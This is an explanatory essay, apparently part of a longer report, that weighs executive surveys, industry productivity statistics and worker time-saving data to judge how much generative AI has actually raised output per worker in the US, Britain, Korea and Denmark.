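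Executives see a firm's sales and payroll, which individual workers usually don't. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported that it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The abstract of the paper's first version, from February, put the share that saw no effect on either jobs or productivity at "over 80%". The ILO brief repeats that figure, but the March revision supersedes it.

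The average reported gain was 0.29%. Yotzov and colleagues offered executives five answers, and counted a gain of more than 5% as 7.5%, a smaller one as 2.5% and no effect as zero. This method is too coarse to detect small gains. If every firm that answered "no effect" had really gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%, but an executive could hardly notice a 0.5% gain when sales vary much more than that from year to year. The question also covered machine learning, robots and driverless vehicles. Only 41% of firms used AI to generate text, so not all of the 0.29% comes from generative AI.

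In the last quarter of 2025, American workers in the Real-Time Population Survey reported saving 2.0% of their hours. The American executives, surveyed in the same quarter, put the productivity gain at less than 0.3%. On these figures, no more than about a seventh of the time saved had turned into higher sales per employee.

British firms' reported gains also differed by industry. They were 0.8% in information and communication, 0.5% in professional and scientific services, and smaller elsewhere. Over the next three years, information and communication firms expected another 2.8%, while firms in construction and in hotels and restaurants expected far less. Nobody has a record of predicting the effect of AI, though the people who made these forecasts have a good record of predicting their own sales.

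A newer round of the same British survey suggests that the gains are growing. Firms put the gain at about 0.5% over three years, up from under 0.3% in the earlier round, according to the Bank of England's November 2026 report, quoted by Heaton (2026) in *Half a per cent in three years*. Heaton explains to business owners that this means one extra job a month for a team that used to handle 200.

Executives in another American survey reported much larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 750 financial executives for *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, and the executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers then calculated the gain from the same executives' estimates of how AI had changed revenue and staff numbers, and it was much smaller in every major industry. For example, if AI had raised revenue by 0.5% and left staffing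 unchanged, the calculated gain would be 0.5%, whatever productivity gain the executive had reported.

Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue lags behind real improvements and leaves out better quality. That is plausible for a new product that has yet to sell. But revenue would also fall short of the reported gains if executives, like programmers and nurses, overestimated how much the tool helped them. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, add that the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and little from cutting costs. Some of that demand may have come from rivals, as with the online marketplace's extra sales.

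### Output per worker in industries that use AI heavily

American industry statistics suggest the opposite. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Eric Basmajian of EPB Research compared the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) with the rest of the private economy. Output per worker in those three has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2% between 2005 and 2022. In the rest, which includes shops, building firms and most care, growth rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

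In a difference-in-differences comparison, the extra growth in the three AI-heavy industries was 2.3 percentage points a year. The information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing, did best. The St. Louis Fed calculates that its productivity grew by 13.7% between mid-2025 and mid-2026, about six times the 2.2% growth across the whole economy.

On 22 October 2026, Joseph Briggs of the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that employment in the industries most exposed to AI had fallen about 10,000 short of its trend over three months, a tiny number given that they employ millions. In a note four days later, the bank's economists found that, outside manufacturing, American industries that relied more on AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. These findings about jobs don't show that AI raised output, and industries that adopted AI quickly may have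 been shrinking for other reasons.

If AI caused the rise in output per worker, the rise should have begun when people started using it. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* dates the start of the rise to 2022, when interest rates were rising. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, and two years later American workers were saving only 1.4% of their hours with generative AI. AI therefore can't explain much of the early growth. It is a more plausible explanation for the jump in the year to mid-2026, when coding agents were spreading.

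The time savings workers report also make the size of the gain hard to explain. Growth of 5% a year instead of 2.2% for three and a half years leaves output per worker about 10% above the old trend. If everyone in the three industries had saved as much time as computer workers now do, and had turned all of it into output, the gain would have been 5%. That would explain about a quarter of the gain in the information sector, where output per job is 19% above trend. But worker surveys miss some gains. The St. Louis Fed points out that they can't capture a task that a firm has automated completely, because no worker remains to report the saving.

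Burn-Murdoch also found that the rise is barely visible in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. British firms use AI almost as widely as American ones (71% against 78% in Yotzov and colleagues' survey), so a general effect of AI should appear there too. British productivity has picked up somewhat since early 2024, but the Bank of England attributes only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to AI, and Heaton notes that productivity in the sector best placed to benefit has not surged. American firms may use the tools more intensively, which would weaken this comparison.

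Output per worker also rises when firms cut staff. Real output in the American information sector grew by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while employment fell by 10%, so output per job rose by 50%. With unchanged employment it would have risen by 35%. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic could have cut jobs without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment changed no differently at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, although their evidence ends in 2024. The information sector also includes firms that rent out computing power, whose output grows when customers buy more AI. Much of that growth comes from new data centres, not from employees working faster.

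AI probably explains part of the recent growth in the information sector, because AI use is heaviest there and the timing fits. We can't tell from these statistics how large that part is, and most of the growth since 2022 seems to have another cause. A better test would compare firms in the sector that adopted AI agents at different times, just as the study of the customer-support company compared engineers who adopted them at different times.

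### Where a gain on one task goes missing

In Korea, generative AI saved far less time across the workforce than on the tasks where it helped most. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time, the largest saving on any task, but the average user saved only 3.8% of working hours, and the average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%. Because output also depends on buildings and machinery, 1.4% more effective labour raises it by less than 1.4%. If labour accounts for 70% of production, for instance, the gain is about 1%. Bank of Korea economists similarly estimated that the economy would have grown by 4.9% instead of 3.9% between late 2022 and mid-2025 if workers had turned all the saved time into output.

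Merola and colleagues use the term "aggregation paradox" for the gap between gains on tasks and gains in the economy. Much of the gap follows from the shallow adoption that Bick and colleagues found. Employers can increase adoption to some extent. In the exposed Danish occupations, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work when their employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged use, supplied a tool and trained people. However, those employers may also have had keener staff.

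Saved time can also become slack, gaps in the working day that nobody fills with more output. The St. Louis Fed's Alexander Bick, one of the economists behind the American survey, expects this to be temporary, because firms will notice and ask for more. Lazer and colleagues have some evidence that firms are starting to do so. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. The extra demands may raise output, or they may just lead to longer to-do lists and hastier checking.

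When workers do use the time they save, the extra work may only lengthen a queue elsewhere, as it did with code review. The ILO brief cites an experiment with Microsoft's office assistant across many firms, in which people spent less time on email and drafting documents but their meetings and team output did not change. In the trades, a roofer who writes quotes in half the time can send out more of them, but a crew with six weeks of work booked won't finish any more roofs. Faster quoting helps the business only if the roofer spends the saved time on the roof or if better quotes bring in more profitable jobs.

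Surveys and company data can miss improvements in quality. The St. Louis Fed notes that some workers may use AI to improve their work instead of finishing it sooner, and neither a question about hours saved nor a count of sales per employee would fully capture that. The problem is worst in care, where statisticians often set output equal to spending. But quality can also fall without being measured, as when a colleague finds errors in a care record months later, so an employer has no reason to assume that the true gain is larger than a disappointing figure.

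In small firms, the gain may go unnoticed because nobody measures it. The ILO brief reports that poor measurement and a lack of performance indicators make it hard for small and medium-sized firms to redirect saved time. If a heating firm that completes 100 jobs a month became 2% more productive, it would complete two more, a difference that a cold spell could easily hide. To detect it, the firm would need at least a year of records on completed jobs, hours worked and return visits, starting before it buys the AI tool.
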